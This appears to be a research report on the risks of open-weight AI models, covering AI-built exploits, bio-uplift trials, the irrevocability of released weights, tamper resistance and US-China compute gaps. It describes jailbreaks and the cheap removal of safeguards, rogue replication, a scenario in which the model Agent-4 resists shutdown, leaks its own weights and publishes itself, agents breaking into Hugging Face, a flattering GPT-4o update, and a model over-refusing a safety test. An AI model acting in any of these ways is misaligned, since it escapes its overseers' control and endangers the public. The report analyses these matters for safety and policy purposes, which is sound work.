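By October, an open-weight model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI experiment on fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet delivered to users. The open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned these fixes into attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks let an attacker read files on a user's computer once the user opened a web page. The fastest took the model 12 hours, and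 each cost about $1,000.

The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preparation, so a newcomer would have needed more than $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the team reported it. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

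The experiment does show that defenders are in a second race, from the publication of a fix to its installation:

exposure = time from published fix to installation − time to build an attack

Firefox now ships updates every week. If Mozilla publishes a fix just after one weekly release and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw, users are exposed for five days. The hospital in the earlier example would be exposed for almost a year. Real attackers can be just as fast once someone publishes attack code for a flaw. CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of the exploitation of such flaws it observed in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours.

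Software makers can shorten the exposure by keeping a fix private until they are ready to deliver it, as Ament and colleagues recommend. This is harder for open-source projects, where volunteers usually discuss and test changes in public. Secrecy may also protect less in future, because AI is getting better at reading finished programs without their source code.

### Black October

Security specialists called October 2026 "Black October" after several severe flaws were disclosed within a few days. The two most serious were in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. They could let an attacker take control of a web server.

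Defenders using closed models found these flaws. In *Black October*, Sundararajan reports that one team used OpenAI's models and another, at the Google-owned security firm Wiz, used in-house ones. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* instead credits the discovery to two members of a defence group led by OpenAI. Neither account mentions an open-weight model, so Black October is evidence of how quickly AI can find flaws but not of what happens when a developer publishes weights.

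The week still showed how a defence can fail after someone finds the flaw. PHP's maintainers gave 18 hours' notice of a fix so website owners could prepare, but details of the flaws leaked more than 12 hours before the fix was due. Governments advised owners to take their sites offline, and several European government sites became unavailable. When the fix arrived, it didn't cover older versions of PHP, so owners of websites on those versions had no fix to install, however long the head start had been. Volunteers did much of the repair work on those versions.

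Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Cloudflare's count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded or which attackers used AI.

Specialists disagreed about what would follow. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he no longer thought people could fix all the bugs, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking*, and Anthropic's deputy security chief doubted that there would be time to protect critical infrastructure. Both companies sell AI for finding flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains a widely used file-transfer program, argued in The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* that AI tends to find exotic bugs that attackers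 can't easily use. The same article reports research showing that the number of flaws discovered had doubled in a year, partly because of AI. That increase alone doesn't favour either side, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders have found and fixed it.

### Attacks that used open-weight models

The clearest evidence of misuse comes from a campaign that CrowdStrike attributed to a Chinese-linked espionage group. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of the organisations. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

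A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions. The agents used familiar techniques and, in at least one case, relied on old access keys that the victim had probably never changed. A Google researcher quoted in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* saw no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement.

An attacker, apparently working alone, has also used DeepSeek on a large scale. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the attacker's AI agent attacked 460 targets and compromised three. Unit 42, which investigated the campaign, found that the attacker used DeepSeek for most of the attack phase and Anthropic's Claude Code only to test connections.

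The confirmed success rates were low, under 5 per cent for the espionage group and under 1 per cent for the lone attacker. But an attacker who can try hundreds of targets with little effort doesn't need a high rate. In both cases, AI seems to have increased the number of targets more than the sophistication of the attacks.

Attackers have misused closed models too. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that a company selling hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that another group used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said hackers want Western models but have to work harder to get past their safeguards. The hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap and has few restrictions.

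| Case | Model | Who used it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's fixes, April | Closed (Mythos Preview) | Defenders | 423 security bugs fixed in a month |
| PHP flaws, October | Closed | Defenders | Two critical flaws found, then leaked before a fix was ready |
| Think tank attack | Closed (ChatGPT) | Attackers | Help with processing stolen data |
| Firefox experiment, October | Open-weight (GLM-5.3) | Researchers | Test attacks on six versions |
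| Attacks in 14 countries, October | Mostly open-weight (DeepSeek) | Attackers | More than 200 targets, nine confirmed intrusions |
| Lone attacker's campaign | Mostly open-weight (DeepSeek) | Attacker | 460 targets, three compromised |

The marginal risk in the DeepSeek cases is hard to estimate. The espionage group's software can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so without DeepSeek the group might have used a closed model and run into stricter safeguards. Attackers can also rent DeepSeek as a service instead of downloading it, and whoever runs the service can ban them. An attack through a rented service would be stronger evidence of DeepSeek's weak safeguards than of the risk from its open weights.

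Both cases also involved a model well behind the frontier. As of August, TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving the stronger Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Attackers may therefore not start with the open-weight model that scores best on a benchmark. A scenario writer should allow extra time for costs to fall, especially for criminals with small budgets.

### Lambert's reconsideration

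In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar capability, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of change. He expected existing attacks to accelerate but did not expect a sudden jump in risk.

Lambert returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) because the disclosures and reported hacks had multiplied. He still largely stood by it but was now nervous, and he admitted that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and difficult change in how companies maintain software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse. But he noted that an attack like Epoch AI's on Firefox requires several more steps before it harms anyone, starting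 with getting people to visit the attacker's page.

A quiet month after GLM-5.3's release was weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice an intrusion for years. But the events of October don't refute Lambert, because closed models found the PHP flaws and the attacks in 14 countries used DeepSeek, not GLM-5.3. TeamT5 said Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks. If AI caused that increase, it fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration, though a doubling is already a serious burden for defenders.

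### Do restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

Many security specialists complain that restrictions bind the people who follow rules. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that stricter release rules and safeguards make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to build new defences. The safety organisation SaferAI ran into this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of its requests that SaferAI couldn't complete a cyber test, while GLM-5.2 refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

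Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Delangue's argument works better for organisations like Hugging Face, which have the staff to build a defence quickly, than for the hospital with its 12-month installation time.

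The complaint gets stronger as open-weight models catch up with restricted ones. While no open-weight model can match a restricted model, the restriction also holds back attackers, who would have to get access under false pretences or steal the weights. Once attackers can download an equivalent, the restriction mainly affects defenders. Developers could therefore give defenders wider access to a model as open-weight models approach its level. OpenAI partly does this with its access tiers, having opened its older cyber model to more customers when the new one arrived.

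A developer of open-weight models can also give defenders a head start. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published the weights later in August. That gave the partners a few weeks at most, much less than the four months that even a browser needs in the calculation above.

### Why biology is different

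The human body can't be patched like software, and the nearest equivalent is a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine nearly 11 months later, in December. With a six-month lag, a vaccine developed at that speed would arrive about five months too late, and vaccinating people would take more time. Defenders also couldn't start developing it until they knew which pathogen to expect.

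Some defences work against many pathogens. Governments can stockpile masks, improve ventilation and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Buterin favours measures like these, and defenders can start on them now. But refitting a country's buildings could take decades, so a few extra months of lag would make little difference to ventilation.

Attackers face a delay of their own in biology. Someone with a hacking model can use it the same day, whereas a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The time-left formula should therefore include the attacker's preparation:

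time left = open-weight lag + attackers' preparation time − time to put defences in place

If AI gives untrained people the missing skill, preparation time could fall sharply. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing a virus. The trial measured marginal risk directly by comparing a group that could use language models with one that had only the internet.

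Only 5.2 per cent of the group with language models completed the core procedure (about four people), compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without (about five). The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or may have more than doubled a novice's chances.

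The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into capable virologists. It provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026 or about people with some scientific training. Open-weight models first passed GPT-5's general score in April 2026, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a novice could do with the best downloadable model that spring. Later open-weight models may help more. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks and found it refused none of the potentially dangerous tasks.

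Trained people matter because there are far fewer of them than novices. Suppose 100,000 people already have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen and one in a million would do so. There is about a 10 per cent chance that the group includes such a person. If AI extends those skills to ten million people, then at the same rate the group almost certainly includes one. The writer of a biological scenario should state both when a published model appears and how many more people it makes capable.

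## What changes when a released model cannot be recalled

In the cyber and biological cases, people do harm with a model that does what they ask. A model can also do harm by pursuing aims its developer never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Either way, a developer that discovers the problem after release can still act if the model is closed, but has given up most of its means of doing so if the weights are open.

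### What publication takes away

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. If it had a similar fault, OpenAI couldn't replace the copies people had already downloaded.

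| Response to a fault | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw it | The developer cuts off every user | The developer can stop offering it, but downloaded copies still work |
| Retrain it | Every user gets the corrected version | The developer can publish a corrected version, which each operator may ignore |
| Monitor its use | The developer can examine all requests | The developer sees only requests to its own service |
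| Ban a user | The user loses access | The user can run a copy |

Retraining is therefore the only response that still partly works after a model's weights are published, and it depends on other people's cooperation. Safeguards don't make up for this limitation, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them cheaply. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. When an operator weakens safeguards by accident, standard tests often miss the change, according to Özcan and colleagues.

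Closed models have serious faults too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in closed models from xAI and Google. But those companies can patch their models for everyone at once.

### A hidden fault, copies without an operator, and too many holders

Scenario writers use irrevocability in several misalignment plots, which differ in who could still switch the model off.

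Suppose a published model behaves well in every test but pursues a different aim in rare situations, and researchers discover this six months later. Few operators want a model that works against them, so a public warning would persuade many to replace it. Misuse is different because the attacker wants the dangerous version. The remaining danger comes from operators who don't hear the warning or don't know that it applies to them. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution in several countries, so a hospital might be running a descendant of the faulty model under another name. Researchers are developing ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which would help the hospital find out. A scenario with a hidden fault should state what share of the copies stay in use and what those copies control.

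In another scenario, copies of a model run with no responsible operator. The model obtains money, rents computing power and installs itself on new machines faster than people can shut it down. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, calls this rogue replication. Warnings don't help here because there is no operator to act on them. Publishing a model makes this scenario easier to start, since the model doesn't have to escape from a developer's servers and anyone can set a copy running. But it could also start without published weights. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses why a model might start an unauthorised deployment inside an AI company.

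Copies that only survive may do limited harm, particularly if better models help the authorities find them. They become much more dangerous if they can also improve themselves. A pause by the leading laboratories could then backfire, because the copies would keep advancing. A writer who uses this plot has to explain where the copies get enough chips to compete with a company's data centres.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Seth Herd, 2024) describes the remaining plot, which assumes that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows orders. Herd doubts that the first people to control an AGI would use it to stop everyone else from building one. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and they might lack the nerve. The number of people controlling an AGI would then grow until one of them told theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd thinks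 the first to do this would probably win, so each of them has a reason to act before the others.

Herd describes a ruthless attacker using an obedient machine, which is strictly a case of human misuse. It becomes a case of misalignment if the holder is merely careless, for example by letting a system improve itself without checking whether its aims have changed. In both cases, the risk depends heavily on the number of holders. Suppose each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster. With five holders, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5 per cent in the first year and 39 per cent over ten years. With 100 holders, it is 63 per cent in the first year alone. Herd similarly concludes that humanity could survive a handful of holders for a while, but not indefinitely.

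One reader of the post saw a contradiction, because if the first attacker can defeat everyone, the first holder could also have stopped the others. Herd's argument can survive this, since the first holder may hesitate to use that power, while in a large group the least scrupulous member decides whether it gets used. Another reader doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology. This objection is more damaging because the plot fails if the other holders can stop an attack. An adaptation therefore needs to explain how the attack works and why nobody can defend against it.

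### When is it worth waiting?

A developer that publishes today can't change its mind, but one that waits can still publish later. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open its option value. For a six-month delay, it depends on four quantities:

- p, the probability that the model has a serious fault
- q, the chance that six more months of testing reveal the fault if it exists
- L, the harm the fault would cause after publication
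- B, the benefit lost by waiting

If the developer corrects any fault it finds before publishing, waiting is worthwhile when

p × q × L > B

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that would cause $50 billion of harm. Six months of testing would have a 40 per cent chance of revealing it, and the delay would cost $100 million in lost benefits. Waiting then prevents an expected $400 million of harm, four times the cost of the delay. The table shows how far each value could change, with the others fixed, before waiting only breaks even.

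| Quantity | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the delay reveals it | 40% | 10% |
| Harm from the fault | $50 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Benefit lost by waiting | $100 million | $400 million |

Delaying a model's release has no option value if nobody tests the model during the delay, however dangerous it may be.

The result also depends on the developer being unable to recall the model. If the developer could recall it quickly enough to prevent 95 per cent of the harm, waiting would save only $20 million, and immediate release would be better. The same model can therefore be ready for closed deployment but not for publication.

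A company may reach a different answer from society. If it would pay for only a tenth of the harm but bear the whole cost of the delay, waiting would save it $40 million and cost it $100 million.

Competitors can also reduce the value of waiting. If there were a 75 per cent chance that another developer's release would cause the same harm anyway, the expected saving would fall to $100 million, the break-even point. This argument is stronger for dangerous skills, which most models of similar ability share, than for a hidden aim that only one model may have.

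The calculation doesn't justify waiting forever. If six months of testing find nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 2 to about 1.2 per cent. Another six months would be worthwhile only if they had at least a 17 per cent chance of revealing a fault if there is one.

A developer can reduce the risk of an irreversible mistake by releasing a model in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend giving limited access first, so the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the irreversible step. Selling closed access during the delay also reduces B, because it preserves much of the benefit. But Moonshot's 12-day delay for Kimi K3.1 Pro left little time to find a subtle fault.

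More technical forms of partial release are less mature. A developer can let users run part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the weights so that nobody can use them without the developer is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion.

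### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights, which is why the refusals are so easy to remove. Researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning that knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material on dangerous biology. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then selected which of these to remove from the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the sensitive topics and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the material when fine-tuned on up to 300 million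 tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

That resistance is impressive compared with other safeguards, but it can be overcome at little expense. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker had suitable data and the skill to use it. In the paper's own experiments on specialised biology models, filtering weakened the models selectively, but cheap fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost capability. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

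Two experiments from 2026 suggest that developers can make this ignorance more durable. Both used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth.

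In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered documents and adjusted the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. This was still only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount used in training.

It is hard to predict how well these methods would work on a leading open-weight model, which can have 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In all three of the 2026 experiments, the methods had a stronger effect on larger models. However, when OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, and the model was no worse at biology than expected from its general ability. Halving the text is much weaker than removing it, so this result is only weak evidence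 about strict filtering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also shows theoretically that even a model trained without any of the harmful data may learn it quickly afterwards.

Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when a developer can remove a whole scientific field. They question whether it can separate offensive hacking from defence, which uses much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's filtered model still solved 81 per cent of the company's cyber problems, which is consistent with this doubt.

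### Protecting and testing the finished model

Other researchers have tried to train a finished model so that later fine-tuning can't easily change it. Casper and colleagues report that the inventors of such methods often claim that they resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but independent testers have needed at most a few hundred steps to undo them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, and found at least one effective way to remove each model's safeguards.

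A developer that can't stop others from modifying its model can at least estimate the worst result before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. The company assumed an expert attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. Its researchers removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as possible at biology and hacking.

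The modified model generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk in both fields. In biology, it roughly matched or slightly outperformed the best existing open-weight models. The extra training barely improved its hacking, and it couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified model didn't reach "High", and OpenAI published the weights.

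This was a much better test than asking the unmodified model dangerous questions. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. But OpenAI used 2025 methods, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods. Better software alone can greatly improve a model, as Booz Allen found with Claude Sonnet 5. A developer should therefore leave a margin between the worst result in its tests and the level it considers unacceptable.

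OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than usual because it could do little after release, though Wallace and colleagues recognised that small increases in risk can accumulate.

None of these methods is designed to find a misaligned model. Filtering may limit the damage such a model could do, because a model that knows little about pathogens is less dangerous whatever its aims. But OpenAI's tests measured how much gpt-oss could help an attacker, so they give little information about what the model might do on its own. If a developer in a scenario "tested the model thoroughly" before publishing it, the scenario should specify what the tests were designed to detect.

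### Risks of keeping the weights closed

Open weights help outsiders find hidden faults. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal calculations and modify it in experiments, whereas those with only an app are limited to studying its outputs. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a release that made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Developers cannot recall a published model when someone finds a fault, but the finding can help them correct the next one. A developer could get some of this benefit by lending the weights to selected researchers before publication, though it might not select its toughest critics.

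Closed deployment can also have irreversible effects. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could contain the agents but couldn't undo the intrusion. If rivals have already distilled a model, withdrawing it doesn't remove what their models learned, and it doesn't recover any stolen weights. A company might also hesitate to switch off a system that brings in most of its revenue or that hospitals and banks rely on. A scenario therefore shouldn't assume that a closed model disappears as soon as someone finds a fault.

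Being able to recall a model protects the public only if the people who control it want to do so. Herd expects those in charge of AGI projects to like power and to prefer their own values to everyone else's. If one company or government had the only powerful system, outsiders could not inspect it properly or use an equivalent system to build a defence. Casper and colleagues count the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights. Herd still prefers a small number of holders, and hopes they would agree to stop further development and share the benefits widely. He fears that someone ruthless will take control first and create a permanent dystopia, which would be as hard to reverse as the release of a model.

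## How diffusion changes the number of AI powers

Publishing model weights lets more states use advanced AI, but it does much less to make those states equal AI powers. It may therefore do less than expected to stop one company or government from controlling AI.

### Openness and the race to the frontier

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is an early analysis of this question. He used "openness" mainly to mean that developers promptly publish their source code, algorithms and research ideas. Developers with access to the same published work would differ mainly in computing power and data, so he expected more of them to stay near the frontier.

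A close race makes it harder for developers to be careful. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. With a one-year lead, it can do the work and stay ahead, but with a one-month lead, doing the work means letting a rival overtake it. Any safeguard that makes the system slower or weaker creates the same problem. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

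Openness makes a single developer less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom also thought developers would race less if they expected to share the benefits even after losing. But he recognised that a developer who can stop publishing at any time can't convincingly promise to share.

He doubted that several powerful AI systems would keep each other in check, because systems built from the same code might all have the same fault. A world with many independent powers would also struggle to control a weapon that favoured attackers. For anyone mainly concerned with preventing human extinction or permanent collapse, he tentatively judged the political effects of a closer race to be negative overall.

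Openness can also change who leads. If progress depends mainly on hardware, shared algorithms help whoever can buy the most chips, usually states and companies that are already powerful. If it depends on one final idea, a small group could find it by building on others' published work. Bostrom couldn't tell which would matter more. Hindustan Times now describes advanced chips as the main driver of AI progress, which favours the already powerful.

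His argument applies only partly to open-weight models. Weights alone do little to help others build the next model, so publishing them should tighten the race less than the full openness he had in mind.

### Two states with the same weights

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up in 2025 but argued that America's greater computing power would matter more. His forecast for the models was too early. In data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months and never by less than four. But his point about computing power holds even if the models are equally good.

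Suppose states A and B have the same model weights, but A has ten times as much computing power. A can run a million copies of the model at once, and B can run 100,000. They are about equal at a task that needs only a few copies, such as searching one program for flaws. But A can do ten times as much work when the work can be divided among more copies.

B can try to catch up by using most of its copies for AI research:

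| Use of the copies | State A | State B, same split as A | State B, research first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 200,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Companies, public services and the army | 800,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

This reduces A's advantage in research from tenfold to 2.5-fold but raises its advantage everywhere else to fortyfold. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related prediction that chip controls will affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A country may have enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to run it for everyone who wants it.

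The real gap between the United States and China is of a similar size. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP thinks this alone should put the American labs 13 months ahead.

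Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If that holds for other ratios,

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power)

A tenfold advantage then amounts to a lead of about 11 months. Sharing today's weights makes A and B equal now, but A's newer models would eventually be about 11 months ahead unless B could learn from A's work.

Other resources can't easily make up for a lack of advanced chips. Qian points out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't use it for AI without advanced chips and memory. China's supposed data advantage is also doubtful, because only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese and developers in both countries train largely on the same internet. Chinese-origin researchers in America have mostly stayed there. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions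 in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

The number of companies is a poor guide to the number of powers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Having so many companies makes Chinese AI hard to stop by targeting one of them, but they share a government and a chip shortage. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

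### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the number of leading AI powers depends on American policy. The company describes two possible worlds and expects AI in 2028 to be powerful enough in both to transform economies and armies.

| | Commanding American lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Washington acts against smuggling, use of foreign data centres and sales of chipmaking equipment | The loopholes stay open and Washington loosens some controls |
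| Distillation | Washington and American companies disrupt it | It continues |
| Chinese lag | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
| Use of AI | American AI dominates outside a few autocracies | China adopts AI faster and sells it cheaply abroad |

Anthropic's introduction warns that China could overtake America, but in the detailed version of the second scenario, Chinese models are still slightly weaker. China gains power by adopting its models more quickly in its economy and armed forces. Even in Anthropic's account, the country with the best model doesn't necessarily gain the most from AI.

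Anthropic has a strong interest in the policies it recommends, because tighter chip controls, a law that clearly makes distillation attacks illegal, and government support for American AI exports would all hurt its Chinese competitors. Those competitors are much cheaper. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which the same shopping website cost $48.99 to build with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3. It also notes that American companies are warning about China just as Anthropic and OpenAI seek trillion-dollar valuations on the stock market.

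IFP's figures allow a rough check of Anthropic's claim. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that China would otherwise lag. Ending distillation would produce a lead of about 13 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. By the formula above, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate of 11 times if Washington tightens its controls, which gives a lead of about 11 months. A lead in the upper part of Anthropic's range would therefore need another cause, such as AI that speeds up AI research.

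This check is no more reliable than IFP's estimate, which relies on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments. But it helps separate policies that Anthropic's scenarios combine. For example, if chip controls hold and distillation continues, the same figures give a lag of about six months, much closer to Anthropic's second scenario than to its first.

Anthropic argues that a large lead would make safety work easier, which fits Bostrom's account of racing. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Anthropic's preferred future would also leave the frontier to a few American companies. That might prevent a Chinese monopoly, but it would give people outside those companies little protection against an American monopoly.

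### Three American rivals and a model that publishes itself

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and its misaligned model, Agent-4, resists shutdown. The Chinese company DeepCent starts more than six months behind, and, as in *AI 2027*, the Chinese government's hackers steal Agent-2 for it.

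In October 2027, Agent-4 secretly helps Chinese hackers steal its weights. DeepCent's own model learns from the copy, and China takes the lead. After both governments decide to stop running Agent-4, it publishes its own weights and offers its services to other countries.

Washington tries to compete by offering 15 per cent of America's AI computing power to states that accept inspections of their data centres. Many accept, but more than a dozen, including India, Brazil and Russia, use Agent-4 instead because they don't want to depend on the United States. They still expect America to outgrow them, since it has far more computing power. By December, America has narrowly regained the lead.

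More than a dozen states can therefore run a model near the frontier, but only the United States and China can keep improving one quickly enough to compete for the lead. The number of leading American developers even falls when two of the three merge, and the president transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company, Elaris.

The weaker states still have influence because they can cause damage. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. Washington then agrees to a treaty even though it is ahead. Diffusion helps these states disrupt more than it helps them compete, and some of their power to disrupt comes from weapons they already had.

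The plot also complicates Bostrom's warning about racing. Its author expects close competition to discourage spending on safety but also to bring powerful products to market sooner, which alerts the public and the government. Having more developers also raises the chances of both a safe system and a dangerous one being built. Elaris succeeds in the story, but the author admits to being more optimistic about this than colleagues at the AI Futures Project. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, took the events seriously but found them a bit too fast and too optimistic.

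### Can a lead grow by itself?

A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and then to models that help build their successors. Parrack similarly expects computing power to increasingly speed up research.

Suppose the leader's research pace doubles every six months and a follower goes through the same stages six months later. The follower stays six months behind, but the capability gap doubles every six months and is 16 times as large after two years. If the follower's pace rises more slowly because it has fewer chips, its lag in months grows too. Open-weight models six months behind the frontier would then do little to balance power between states, although criminals could still misuse them.

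If AI speeds up research only slightly, followers stay about as close to the leader as they were. Ideas also spread between developers, sometimes quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Followers can also use the leader's models in their own research, unless the leader keeps its best ones private.

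The evidence from 2026 doesn't show a lead growing by itself. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, close to Epoch AI's average for earlier years. News reports suggest larger swings. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the performance gap at about 3 per cent. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. These reports use different measures, so they don't establish a trend.

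A stable lag doesn't rule out a self-reinforcing lead either. Chinese developers may have offset a growing American advantage by copying more. American companies also keep some of their best models private for months, which is why ChinaTalk adds about two months to the measured lag. Those private models are the most likely to speed up research.

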